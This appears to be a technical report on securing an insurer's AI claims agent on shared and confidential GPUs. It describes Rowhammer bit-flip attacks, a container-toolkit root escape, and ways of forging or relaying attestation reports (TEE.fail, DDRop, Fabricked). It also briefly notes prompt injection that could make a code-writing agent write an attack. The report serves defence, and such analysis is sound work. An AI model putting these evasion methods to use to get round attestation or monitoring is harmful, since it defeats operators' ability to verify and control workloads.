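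Error correction still slows an attacker down. GPUThor took over the A6000 in just over a minute with error correction off. With it on, the search for usable errors took about four days, although the final attack still took less than two minutes. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had the card to itself, which makes its memory layout predictable. One lucky error on one card proves that the attack is possible, but is little evidence of how often it would work on a busy machine. An operator with these cards should turn on both error correction and the IOMMU, because an attacker then has to find a rare three-bit error instead of a much more common two-bit one.

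Error correction can also help reveal an attack. An administrator who monitors the corrected-error count should see it rise during a four-day search, and can stop the job responsible. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then barely moves, so a steady reading late in an attack may be misleading.

A less ambitious attacker can crash the GPU. On these cards, one uncorrectable error ends every program on the GPU and forces a reset. Lin and colleagues could cause about one such error an hour. If each repair takes 18 minutes, as an earlier study of cloud machines found, the card is out of service about 23% of the time. After nine errors in one memory bank, which took 18 hours to cause, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for replacement.

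The team reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked for an embargo until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. Amir (2026) points out in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that by then NVIDIA had spent a year telling customers that error correction was the solution to Rowhammer.

### Which GPUs are at risk

GPUThor flipped bits on four cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all of which are workstation models with GDDR6 memory. It produced no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards that Lin and colleagues tried, or on cards with HBM, the stacked memory in most large data-centre GPUs, including the H100 and GH200. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the RTX 3060, a consumer card, is also vulnerable to GDDRHammer, and that nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack outside a laboratory.

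As of October 2026, no published attack seems to have flipped bits in HBM on a GPU such as the H100, but that may change. Researchers increased the number of flips on the A6000 about 7,000-fold in roughly a year by finding better attack patterns, with no change to the hardware. NVIDIA's notice lists several GPU generations that may be affected, including Hopper, the H100's generation. Researchers have also flipped bits in HBM2 chips on a laboratory test board.

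If somebody finds a pattern that works on HBM, the rest of the attack is largely ready. GPUBreach's attack on the driver doesn't depend on the type of GPU, and Lin and colleagues got it to work with simulated bit flips on an L4, a newer server card. They list its effect on MIG instances as unknown. The attack shouldn't work as it stands on time-sliced virtual GPUs, because NVIDIA disables a memory feature it needs there.

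### An ordinary software escape

An attacker may be able to take control of the host through software alone. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that makes a GPU available inside a container. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, including one that tells Linux to load a particular library into a program. An attacker could put a hostile library in the image, and the helper would run it as root.

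Wiz exploited a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit with only three lines in the file that defines a container image. NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

This attack takes far less effort than four days of hammering, and it works whatever type of memory the GPU has. MIG doesn't stop it, because the helper runs on the host before the tenant's program starts. A virtual machine limits the damage, since the attacker becomes root only inside it. For most platforms, installing updates promptly and giving each tenant its own virtual machine will probably prevent more takeovers than changing GPUs.

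### Which tenants can share a GPU

The operator should first look at what each tenant can run. A customer who only sends prompts to an inference server can test guesses against a shared cache but can't hammer memory or time the hardware directly. A customer who runs GPU programs can try all the hardware attacks, and one who supplies container images can exploit flaws like the one in the toolkit. An agent that writes and runs its own GPU code should be grouped with customers who run GPU programs, even if its owner is honest, because a hidden instruction could make it write an attack.

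The decision also depends on what an attacker would gain by taking over the GPU machine. The claims agent doesn't need a GPU, so the insurer can run the agent's container and tool server on machines without one. Someone who takes over the GPU machine can then read claims and replies but won't find a payment credential.

The attacker could still write false replies. If the model refuses a claim and the attacker changes its reply to an approval of 480 dollars, the agent's code will send the approval with a valid token. The payment system's usual limits would keep the loss small. An agent that administers a cluster might have no such limits, and a false reply could make it delete a production database. Operators tend to place workloads by how confidential their data is, but for agents they should also consider the worst harm a false reply could cause.

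| Workload | Who may share the GPU | Suitable arrangement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test chatbot with public data and no tools | Other teams in the same company | Time-slicing | Slow replies at busy times |
| Claims model, with payment limits enforced elsewhere | Strangers, if the insurer accepts that they may learn the model's name and rough prompt lengths | A virtual machine with its own MIG instance, on a GPU with HBM | Space left unused in a fixed-size instance |
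| Agent that writes and runs GPU code | Nobody | A virtual machine with a whole GPU, on a host that holds no other agent's credentials | A GPU that sits idle while the agent thinks |
| Model that directs an agent with administrator's rights | Nobody | A whole server | Every GPU in the server, busy or not |

Unrelated customers should not share the GDDR6 cards that GPUThor broke, even with error correction on. Those cards are better suited to a single company's workloads, and the company should still keep payment credentials off their host.

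The stricter arrangements can be expensive. If the insurer's model fits on the smallest of seven MIG instances, reserving a whole GPU means paying for about seven times as much hardware, and reserving an eight-GPU server means paying for about 56 times as much. The insurer can recover much of this cost by running its other models on the same hardware, since its own fraud-detection model poses less risk than a stranger's workload. Error correction is cheap by comparison. If it slows the workload by the full 10%, the insurer must buy about 11% more cards to do the same work.

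The insurer doesn't need a dedicated GPU for small claims. A neighbour who finds out that a claim took 900 tokens learns very little without knowing whose claim it was. The money would be better spent on separate machines for the agent and its credentials, and on a payment system that enforces its own limits. A dedicated GPU would be worth it if the insurer raised the agent's limit from $500 to $50,000, because a single false reply could then cost more than months of GPU rental.

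## How attestation ties a credential to a protected machine

A dedicated GPU keeps other tenants away from the insurer's claims, but the operator's administrators can still read the machine's memory, including the claims agent's private key. An intruder who becomes root through Rowhammer or a flaw in the container software can do the same. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to keep both out. It also produces evidence of which software started inside it, and the insurer can refuse to issue a credential without that evidence.

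### Protected virtual machines

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and change everything in a virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are processor features that prevent this. A virtual machine that uses them is called a confidential virtual machine.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which treats the hypervisor as an attacker. A small security processor on the same chip creates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine. The memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on its way back, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets only ciphertext. The chip also encrypts the virtual machine's registers whenever the hypervisor takes over.

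Encryption alone wouldn't stop the hypervisor from putting back an old encrypted page, such as one from before a handler closed a claim. The hardware therefore keeps a table of which pages belong to which virtual machine, and tampering causes an error that the virtual machine can detect.

The hypervisor provides the disks and the network, so software inside the virtual machine has to encrypt whatever it stores or sends. The operator can also switch the virtual machine off, which neither AMD nor Intel tries to prevent. The insurer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the software it runs inside the virtual machine, and whoever has physical possession of the server.

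### Protected GPUs

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The mode works only together with a confidential virtual machine. When the insurer's inference server sends a prompt to the GPU, the data takes this route:

1. At start-up, the driver inside the virtual machine and a security processor inside the GPU agree on secret keys.
2. The driver encrypts the prompt and copies it to a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach.
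3. The GPU fetches the encrypted prompt, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.
4. The reply returns the same way.

On the H100, the prompt is unencrypted once it reaches GPU memory, and a hardware firewall keeps the host out. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested the part of this firewall that hides the GPU's control registers by reading about 4.2 million register addresses, as a hostile host might. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't published what those registers do.

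The encrypted path also has gaps. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the queue's bookkeeping readable. A hostile host could see when the driver sends commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them, though this wouldn't reveal the text of a claim. The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping.

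Blackwell, the next generation, adds encryption on the NVLink connections between GPUs. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), it can also replace the bounce buffer with encryption built into the connection, if the processor, driver and firmware support this.

| Where the claim text is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's main memory | Encrypted by the processor | Encrypted by the processor |
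| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Readable, behind a firewall | Behind a firewall, and reportedly encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Accounts are unclear on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says they do. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, but their list of what confidential mode encrypts includes only the processor link, the command channel and NVLink. Whether the memory is encrypted matters little against a dishonest administrator, who would have to get past the firewall either way. To tap the memory directly, an attacker would have to open the chip package and would probably destroy it.

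Rubin is NVIDIA's third GPU generation with a confidential mode. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 creates one protected area across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Super Protocol (2026), a vendor of confidential-computing software, still listed the system under "expected" on 21 October.

### From a key in the chip to a released secret

The insurer can't see whether the operator really started a confidential virtual machine or only claims to have. Attestation lets the insurer check, using a statement signed by the hardware. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) summarises the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard names for the participants. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to make a decision. Here the attester is the virtual machine, and the relying party is whichever service holds the secret.

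1. **Key.** AMD burns secret values into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a signing key from them and from its firmware version, and AMD issues a certificate for that key. NVIDIA's GPUs also have a factory-set key and a chain of certificates that leads back to NVIDIA.
2. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a hash of the software loaded into it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes.
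3. **Report.** The virtual machine requests an attestation report. The security processor fills in the measurement and firmware versions, adds 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies, and signs the result.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and certificates, then compares the measurement with reference values, the hashes of software that the insurer has approved. It should also reject old firmware and any virtual machine that allows debugging.
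5. **Release.** If everything matches, a key broker sends the virtual machine a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

The measurement on an AMD chip is a chain. For each page of memory that it loads, the security processor computes

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions),

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. One changed byte gives a different final digest, and so does loading the same pages in a different order. The insurer can build the same image itself and work out in advance what the digest should be.

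In a typical set-up the digest covers the virtual machine's firmware, operating-system kernel, initial files and start-up settings. It doesn't cover programs loaded later from a disk or the network, which would normally include the claims agent's container image. The measured start-up software therefore has to check the image's signature before running it.

The verifier compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware. An H100 report has room for 64 measurements, and a single mismatch means the GPU isn't in the expected state. The verifier also queries NVIDIA to check whether it has revoked any of the certificates. NVIDIA runs a service that checks the reports from the GPU and the processor together.

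An operator who ran the verifier could approve any software. In NVIDIA's usual arrangement, described in *Deploy Confidential Containers*, the attestation service runs in a separate, trusted environment. The insurer could run the verifier and the key broker on its own premises, since neither needs a GPU.

### A certificate for one key

For access to the payment system, a certificate for a key that never leaves the claims agent's protected virtual machine is safer than a password sent by the key broker. Anyone who obtained the password could use it from another machine. Asad and colleagues describe a way to set up such a certificate for encrypted connections. The virtual machine creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key into the report, in a 64-byte field whose contents it controls. The hardware's signature covers the hash and so links the key to the measured software.

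The same method works for issuing credentials. Suppose the claims agent starts in a confidential virtual machine without a GPU, and the insurer runs an issuer on its own premises. The issuer wants evidence before it signs a certificate in the agent's name, and the exchange could run like this:

| Message | Content | What the recipient can now establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Virtual machine to issuer | A request for a certificate | Nothing, because anyone could have sent it |
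| 2. Issuer to virtual machine | A random nonce | That its report must include this number |
| 3. Virtual machine to security processor | A hash of its new public key, and the nonce | Which virtual machine is asking, but not what the 64 bytes mean |
| 4. Security processor to virtual machine | The signed report | That it has a report for its own key |
| 5. Virtual machine to issuer | The report, the public key, and a request signed with the private key | That the sender holds the private key, and that the report contains this key's hash and the right nonce. The report could still be a fake |
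| 6. Issuer to verifier | The report | That the chip is genuine, its firmware is recent, and the measurement matches an approved release. It learns nothing about any claim |
| 7. Verifier to issuer | A signed result | That the private key belongs to a protected virtual machine that started with approved software |
| 8. Issuer to virtual machine | A one-hour certificate for this public key, in the name spiffe://insurer.example/claims-agent | That it can now identify itself to other systems |
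| 9. Virtual machine to payment system | The certificate, proof that it holds the private key, and the delegated token from Maria | That the issuer vouches for this agent and that the agent is acting for Maria |

A 32-byte hash and a 32-byte nonce fill the 64 bytes. The payment system never handles a hardware report, so the insurer doesn't have to change that system, but the insurer must trust that the issuer has checked a report.

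The operator carries all the network messages and could copy or change any that aren't encrypted, but it would gain very little by doing so. The certificate is useless without the private key, which exists only in encrypted memory. If the operator substitutes its own public key in message 5, the hash no longer matches. If it replays an old report, the nonce is wrong. If it starts a modified version of the measured software, the measurement changes and the verifier rejects it.

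The virtual machine has to create the key pair after it starts, because the operator supplies the startup image and could read any private key stored in it.

Every renewal should repeat the whole exchange, because otherwise the certificate becomes standing privilege. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, estimates that a remote attestation takes 200 milliseconds or more. That delay is negligible once an hour, but repeating it for every tool call would add at least four seconds to a claim with 20 calls. Sharma proposes attesting once per period, 60 seconds in a medical example, and relying on the result until the period ends. The design also ties each short-lived access token to the measurement, so a process on a compromised host can't reuse it. Sharma has not yet tested the design on real TEE hardware.

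SPIRE, the workload-identity software described earlier, doesn't do all this on its own. Its helper program relies on the operating-system kernel, which the operator controls on an ordinary host. The insurer should run the helper inside the protected virtual machine, where the measurement covers the kernel. *Federating Trust Perimeters* describes an experimental plugin that lets SPIRE issue identities on a machine only if it has passed a separate integrity check. The paper also lists two drafts that would connect hardware evidence to workload credentials, but the standards body has adopted neither. For now, an insurer has to build part of this connection itself or buy it from a vendor.

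If the tool server holds the payment credential, it needs the same protection as the agent. Otherwise the operator could copy the credential from the server.

### Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that brings this protection to Kubernetes. It builds on Kata Containers, which runs each pod in a small virtual machine to protect the host from the pod. Confidential Containers makes that virtual machine confidential, which also protects the pod from the host.

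The owner requests this by setting a particular runtime class in the pod's definition. The virtual machine then downloads and unpacks the container image inside its encrypted memory, where the host can't read or change it. When the workload needs a secret, the attestation agent, a program in the virtual machine, collects the evidence and sends it to an outside key broker.

In an ordinary pod, the insurer has to trust the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the kubelet and every cluster administrator not to read its claims. Confidential Containers removes the need to trust any of these. The insurer still has to trust the chips and their firmware, the small operating system inside the virtual machine, the agent's own code, and the attestation service and key broker. NVIDIA keeps the inner operating system minimal for this reason.

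An ordinary Kubernetes Secret doesn't fit this model because it passes through the cluster's control software, which is now untrusted. The agent should get its credentials from the key broker or the issuer instead. The operator also can no longer see inside the workload. A tool that looks for intruders by reading the host's memory would find only ciphertext, so the insurer would have to run its own monitor inside the virtual machine.

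An operator can install Confidential Containers without setting up attestation, which is an additional step in NVIDIA's instructions. Without attestation, the pod's memory would still be encrypted, but the insurer would have to trust the operator's claim that it was.

### Can tenants share a GPU in confidential mode?

NVIDIA's pages differ on whether tenants can share a GPU under confidential computing. NVIDIA says on its MIG product page that up to seven instances can isolate their tenants "with confidential computing", and its specifications list seven "secure tenants" per GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe only passthrough of whole GPUs and state that virtual machines don't share them.

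The more technical documents agree with the white paper. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, the current list for Confidential Containers, includes the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000, all with passthrough only. The release notes for NVIDIA's 580 driver also list only passthrough modes. In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer reported that MIG could not be enabled once confidential mode was on, and a reply said the combination "is not currently supported". The reply is undated and its writer's role is unclear, so it is weaker evidence than the documentation.

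The confusion may go back to NVIDIA's original plans. In *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user points out that the first white paper showed several tenants on one GPU, but the newer paper leaves this case out. The hardware may well support it, but the researchers who found leaks in the H100's cache had no driver for combining confidential computing with several tenants on one GPU either.

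As of October 2026, an operator should therefore assume that confidential mode requires a whole GPU for each tenant. For Confidential Containers, NVIDIA also requires all the GPUs on a host to be in confidential mode and to belong to one virtual machine, so one tenant gets all eight GPUs on an eight-GPU server.

Tenants can still share a GPU indirectly by sending their prompts to one inference server inside a confidential virtual machine. Each tenant can check the server's measurement before sending anything, and the operator can't read the prompts. A bug in the server's code could still mix up tenants' data, but attestation at least lets the insurer insist on a version that gives each tenant a separate prompt cache.

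At the other extreme, in NVIDIA's "Confidential Bare-Metal", a company takes over a whole machine and runs everything on it. Super Protocol notes that the company must build and secure the host's operating system itself. This suits an AI laboratory protecting its model weights better than an insurer processing a carpet claim.

### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA advertises inference at up to 98% of unprotected speed on Blackwell. In NVIDIA's own test of a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, and only two of the 14 measurements reached 98%.

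Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting small slowdowns, but they also published some very large ones. On the older H100, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) tested a server that repeatedly swaps several models in and out of one GPU. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, so protection reduced it by about 31% to 41%.

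| Workload | GPU | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | B200 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, long replies | B200 | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model on eight GPUs | B200 | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 397-billion-parameter model, various loads | B300 | 1.0% to 7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
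| Several models swapped in and out of one GPU | H100 | About 31% to 41% | *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* |
| One GPU, inference software as shipped | B200 | 35% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |

Confidential mode hardly slows the calculations. Most of the delay comes from communication, and much of that from starting GPU kernels. Each start takes about 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, up from 3.5, because the command has to travel through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that starts about 181 kernels for each step of text generation. Confidential mode lengthened a step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded all the kernels as a CUDA graph, which the program submits as a single unit, a step took 2.59 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.50 without it.

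This explains why the same GPU can lose 1% or 39%. It also fits *EnclaveX* (2026), which found that the penalty on an H200 was high for short inputs and small batches and fell as they grew. A larger batch gives the GPU more work for each start.

NVIDIA's figures for short prompts show the reverse, with the loss rising from 2.0% at four simultaneous requests to 7.5% at 128. The likely reason is the encryption on NVLink. At one byte per parameter, the 397-billion-parameter model is too big for a single B300, so the GPUs had to exchange data constantly, and the overhead of encrypting that data doesn't shrink as batches grow. This overhead slows training the most. If throughput fell by 10% to 13%, the rates for eight GPUs, the insurer's three-day training job for its fraud model would take eight to eleven hours longer.

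Swapping models is slow because the weights have to cross the encrypted link between processor and GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on that link, so loading a 140 GB model would take at least 14 seconds. An insurer that uses confidential mode should keep its model loaded.

Unlike most of these tests, the claims agent reads long documents and often replies with a short tool request. NVIDIA's test, for example, used replies of about 1,000 tokens. Asad and Grunseid name long inputs with short outputs as one of the patterns behind losses of 30% to 40%, mainly because GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process a prompt. A model that fits on one GPU avoids that exchange. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start and attest, which would matter to an insurer that starts a new one for every claim.

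The loss of speed may cost the insurer less than reserving a whole GPU for a model that fits on a seventh of one. The insurer should first protect the agent and the tool server, because they hold the credentials and need no GPU, and one physical server can run many confidential virtual machines for different tenants. It should pay for a confidential GPU only if it can't accept the operator reading its claims.

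## What attestation does not establish about an agent

Suppose the claims agent now runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the issuer has accepted its attestation report and signed its certificate. The payment system receives a request for 480 dollars. The report is a reason to trust that request only if five premises are true:

1. The report comes from genuine hardware.
2. It describes this machine and this session.
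3. The measurement covers everything that shapes the agent's behaviour.
4. The measured software is one identifiable agent.
5. Knowing which agent it is tells the insurer what the agent will do.

The premises about the hardware mostly fail when somebody attacks it. The premises about the agent can fail on an ordinary working day.

### Stolen attestation keys

An attestation report can be trusted only if the key that signs it is secret. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted such a key from an Intel server that Intel's own check rated fully up to date. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and exposes the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of this equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

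The traffic is encrypted, but current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The attack uses this as follows:

1. The attacker, who already controls the host's operating system, moves the memory of Intel's signing program onto the module with the interposer.
2. The signing program fills a table with values it will need, and the attacker records the ciphertext of each entry.
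3. While the program signs one report, it looks up table entries in an order that depends on a secret number. The attacker matches the ciphertexts on the wire to the table and so recovers the number.
4. The signing key follows from that number by simple arithmetic.

With the key, the attacker can sign a report for software that has no protection. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs.

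NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on a confidential virtual machine, so breaking Intel's confidential mode also broke NVIDIA's. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own, while running GPU work without any protection.

Researchers recovered a signing key from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's processors. The claims agent proves its identity with the same kind of key. Anyone who copied the agent's key could pose as the agent from another machine until the certificate expired.

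### Who can accept the vendors' reply

Intel replied in its *TEE.fail* notice (2025) that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its protection. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel has also indicated that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so the weakness will remain for the life of the hardware. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to address.

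AMD had stated the limit in its technical paper before the attack, so it broke no written promise. Whether its reply helps depends on whom the customer distrusts. An insurer that rents from a large cloud provider may trust the provider to guard its buildings and mainly fear remote intruders or an administrator at a keyboard. The reply is reasonable for that insurer because the attack needs somebody at the rack. It does not help an insurer that distrusts the operator as an organisation, because the operator owns the rack. It also does not help a network that admits anyone's server on the strength of its attestation report, as some blockchain projects did.

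### A cheaper device and two attacks without one

In September, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) published a second interposer attack, *DDRop*. Their device costs 159 dollars in parts and takes minutes to install. It drops writes to memory by introducing an error into the write command and suppressing the alert that should follow. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the old data decrypts correctly and the hardware doesn't check whether it is current.

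On Intel's TDX, an attacker can start a virtual machine with a backdoor, use dropped writes to take over its page tables, and overwrite its launch measurement with that of approved software. The genuine processor then signs this false measurement. Revoking stolen keys wouldn't help, because no key has leaked.

The attacker can also corrupt the settings of someone else's virtual machine. Each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, which lets the host read the victim's memory. The attacker then restores the original settings, and the victim's attestation status never changes. A stricter integrity mode on Intel's processors prevents this attack but not the forged measurement.

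SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect on AMD's processors. Both vendors again answered that the attack falls outside their threat models because it requires physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that one brief visit is enough, and that access could come through rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, or government compulsion.

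Two other attacks on AMD processors require no physical access to the machine. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one of them, Fabricked, in April 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The motherboard's firmware, which the operator controls, is supposed to lock the chip's memory routing during start-up. Malicious firmware skips this step, then diverts the writes that should set up the table of which memory pages belong to which virtual machine. The chip reports that protection is on, but the host can read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD has released firmware updates.

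A verifier that rejects old firmware should be safe from Fabricked, because AMD ties the signing key to the firmware version. For one layer of firmware, the chip derives a seed for each version v from 0 to 255 like this:

seed(255) = root seed, and seed(v) = hash(seed(v + 1)).

Firmware at version 10 receives seed(10). It can compute the seeds for earlier versions, but it can't reverse the hash to get the seed for version 11. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore can't sign as newer firmware without the root seed.

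*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) obtained the root seed on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP, by using a flaw in how the chip decrypts firmware to run custom code on its security processor. The root seed sits in 256 fuses, each of which can change once from 0 to 1. The chip blocks reading the fuses but not writing them. An attacker can therefore set one fuse to 1, restart the machine and check whether the derived key changes, which happens only if the fuse held a 0. After repeating this for all 256 fuses, the attacker knows the original seed and can forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including ones that AMD hasn't released yet.

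An administrator could do all of this remotely, so a threat model that excludes physical attacks still has to account for it. Most of the repairs Shen and Qin propose, such as write protection for the fuses, require changes to the chip's design. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan. An insurer worried about its operator should have its verifier refuse Milan processors, even if they report the latest firmware.

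### A genuine report about the wrong machine

A true report can also come from a machine other than the one at the other end of the connection. The nonce in the issuer's exchange rules out stale reports but not relays, in which an attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine machine and passes back the fresh report.

The hash of the agent's public key closes most of this gap because the attacker doesn't hold the matching private key, but the gap reopens if that key leaks. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the general point that a valid identity and a valid report prove little if they belong to different endpoints. It notes that earlier research used stolen reusable credentials to relay reports in some existing designs.

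According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None prevented relay attacks, in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group is now using formal verification while it writes a standard.

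*Session Attestation* proposes TLSLatch, a tool that attests the temporary key a server creates for each new connection and holds back the client's sensitive data until the check succeeds. A previously stolen certificate key should then be useless for a relay attack, and neither the applications nor their certificates have to change.

None of these methods shows where the machine is. Suppose an attacker buys a genuine server, starts the approved inference software on it, fits an interposer and diverts the claims agent's connection to it. Every field in the attestation report would be correct, but the attacker could still read the claims.

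*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) uses a second certificate to link a server to the organisation that runs it. Each processor has a unique number that appears in its attestation report. The organisation signs a certificate for that number, and the verifier checks that the numbers in the certificate and the report match. An attacker's own server has a different number, so it fails this check even if the attacker has stolen its key and can forge its reports. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can revoke a certificate when it sells a server, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

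| Way to show who runs the machine | Where it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Intel, AMD and, so far only in emulation, Arm | A prototype |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Intel only | Few tools support it yet |
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key tied to a cloud provider | AMD only | Meant for cloud providers |
| Designs that use a separate security chip or a virtual one | Depends on the platform | About 300 to 550 milliseconds per report, and a second device to trust |

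All of these show who manages the server, but they can't detect whether that organisation's own technician has fitted an interposer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also finds that Microsoft's evidence identified the machine as Microsoft's, while Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines provided no equivalent, although Google was reportedly working on one. An insurer that rents a few fixed servers can more simply keep a list of their processor numbers and refuse all others.

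### Pairing the processor with the GPU

A GPU signs its own report, and a nonce can show that the report is fresh, but these alone don't show that the GPU is attached to the insurer's virtual machine. Joint evidence is meant to show this. *C8s* (2026) describes a Kubernetes design that includes the GPU's evidence in the machine's combined report and uses the processor as the trust anchor. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure.

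If the processor's report is genuine, approved software inside the virtual machine can be trusted to collect the evidence from its own GPU. But someone who can forge the processor's report can attach any GPU's report to it, as Chuang and colleagues did. Joint evidence is therefore worth requiring, but it can't be stronger than the processor's report. Independent review is also difficult because NVIDIA doesn't publish full specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct how the system works from scattered sources.

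### What arrives after start-up

Even if the hardware is sound and the report belongs to the right machine, the launch measurement describes only what the security processor loaded at start-up, and much of what decides a carpet claim arrives later.

| What shapes the decision | When it arrives | Does the launch measurement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system kernel and start-up settings | At start-up | Yes |
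| Hardware description tables from the host | At start-up | Not on every platform |
| The agent's container image | After start-up | Indirectly, if measured software checks its signature |
| Instructions, tool list and limits | With the image or later | Only if the signed image contains them |
| Model weights | When the inference server loads them | Only if that server measures them |
| Notes from earlier claims | During work | No |
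| The invoice and the tools' results | During work | No |

Attestation can miss code that the host supplies through the hardware description tables. These tables list the guest's devices for its kernel, but they can also contain small programs, which the kernel runs. In an attack called BadAML, the host used the tables to run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine without changing the launch measurement.

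Requesting a new report every hour doesn't reveal whether an agent has been compromised since launch. Each report contains the same launch measurement and shows that the chip's firmware is still acceptable and that the virtual machine still holds its key. If an invoice exploited a bug in the agent's document reader at noon, the afternoon report would look exactly like the morning's. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier research that, for this reason, called for attestation to cover what a program does at run time.

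One remedy is to measure more. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a platform that measures the agent's code, models, adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model) and policy. After each run, Omega adds hashes of the user's input, the user's policy and the result, together with a nonce. To save work, it computes only the new hashes each time. With this record, the insurer could prove which model version approved a claim and which text the model had processed. It could also detect the overnight model change, which an ordinary workload certificate would not reveal.

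Omega can measure the model because the model runs on the platform. If the agent calls a model hosted by another company, the agent's attestation report covers only the code that makes the call. *AI Identity* (2026) points to a separate technique, SVIP, for attesting that a particular model produced a particular output.

Another proposal is to measure a safety filter instead of the agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts a public filter inside a measured program. The developer's private agent is loaded afterwards and isn't measured, but its messages have to pass through the filter. Each response comes with a new report that contains a hash of the input and output. A customer can then check, without seeing the agent's code, that the filter ran.

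In tests, verification of the proof caught all 10 changes to the filter's code and all 200 changes to reports or responses. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds, so a claim with 20 model calls would take about two seconds longer. Generating responses took 25% to 38% longer inside the TEE than outside it. The set-up also needed a larger machine, which cost about 18 times as much per hour, though still only 19 cents.

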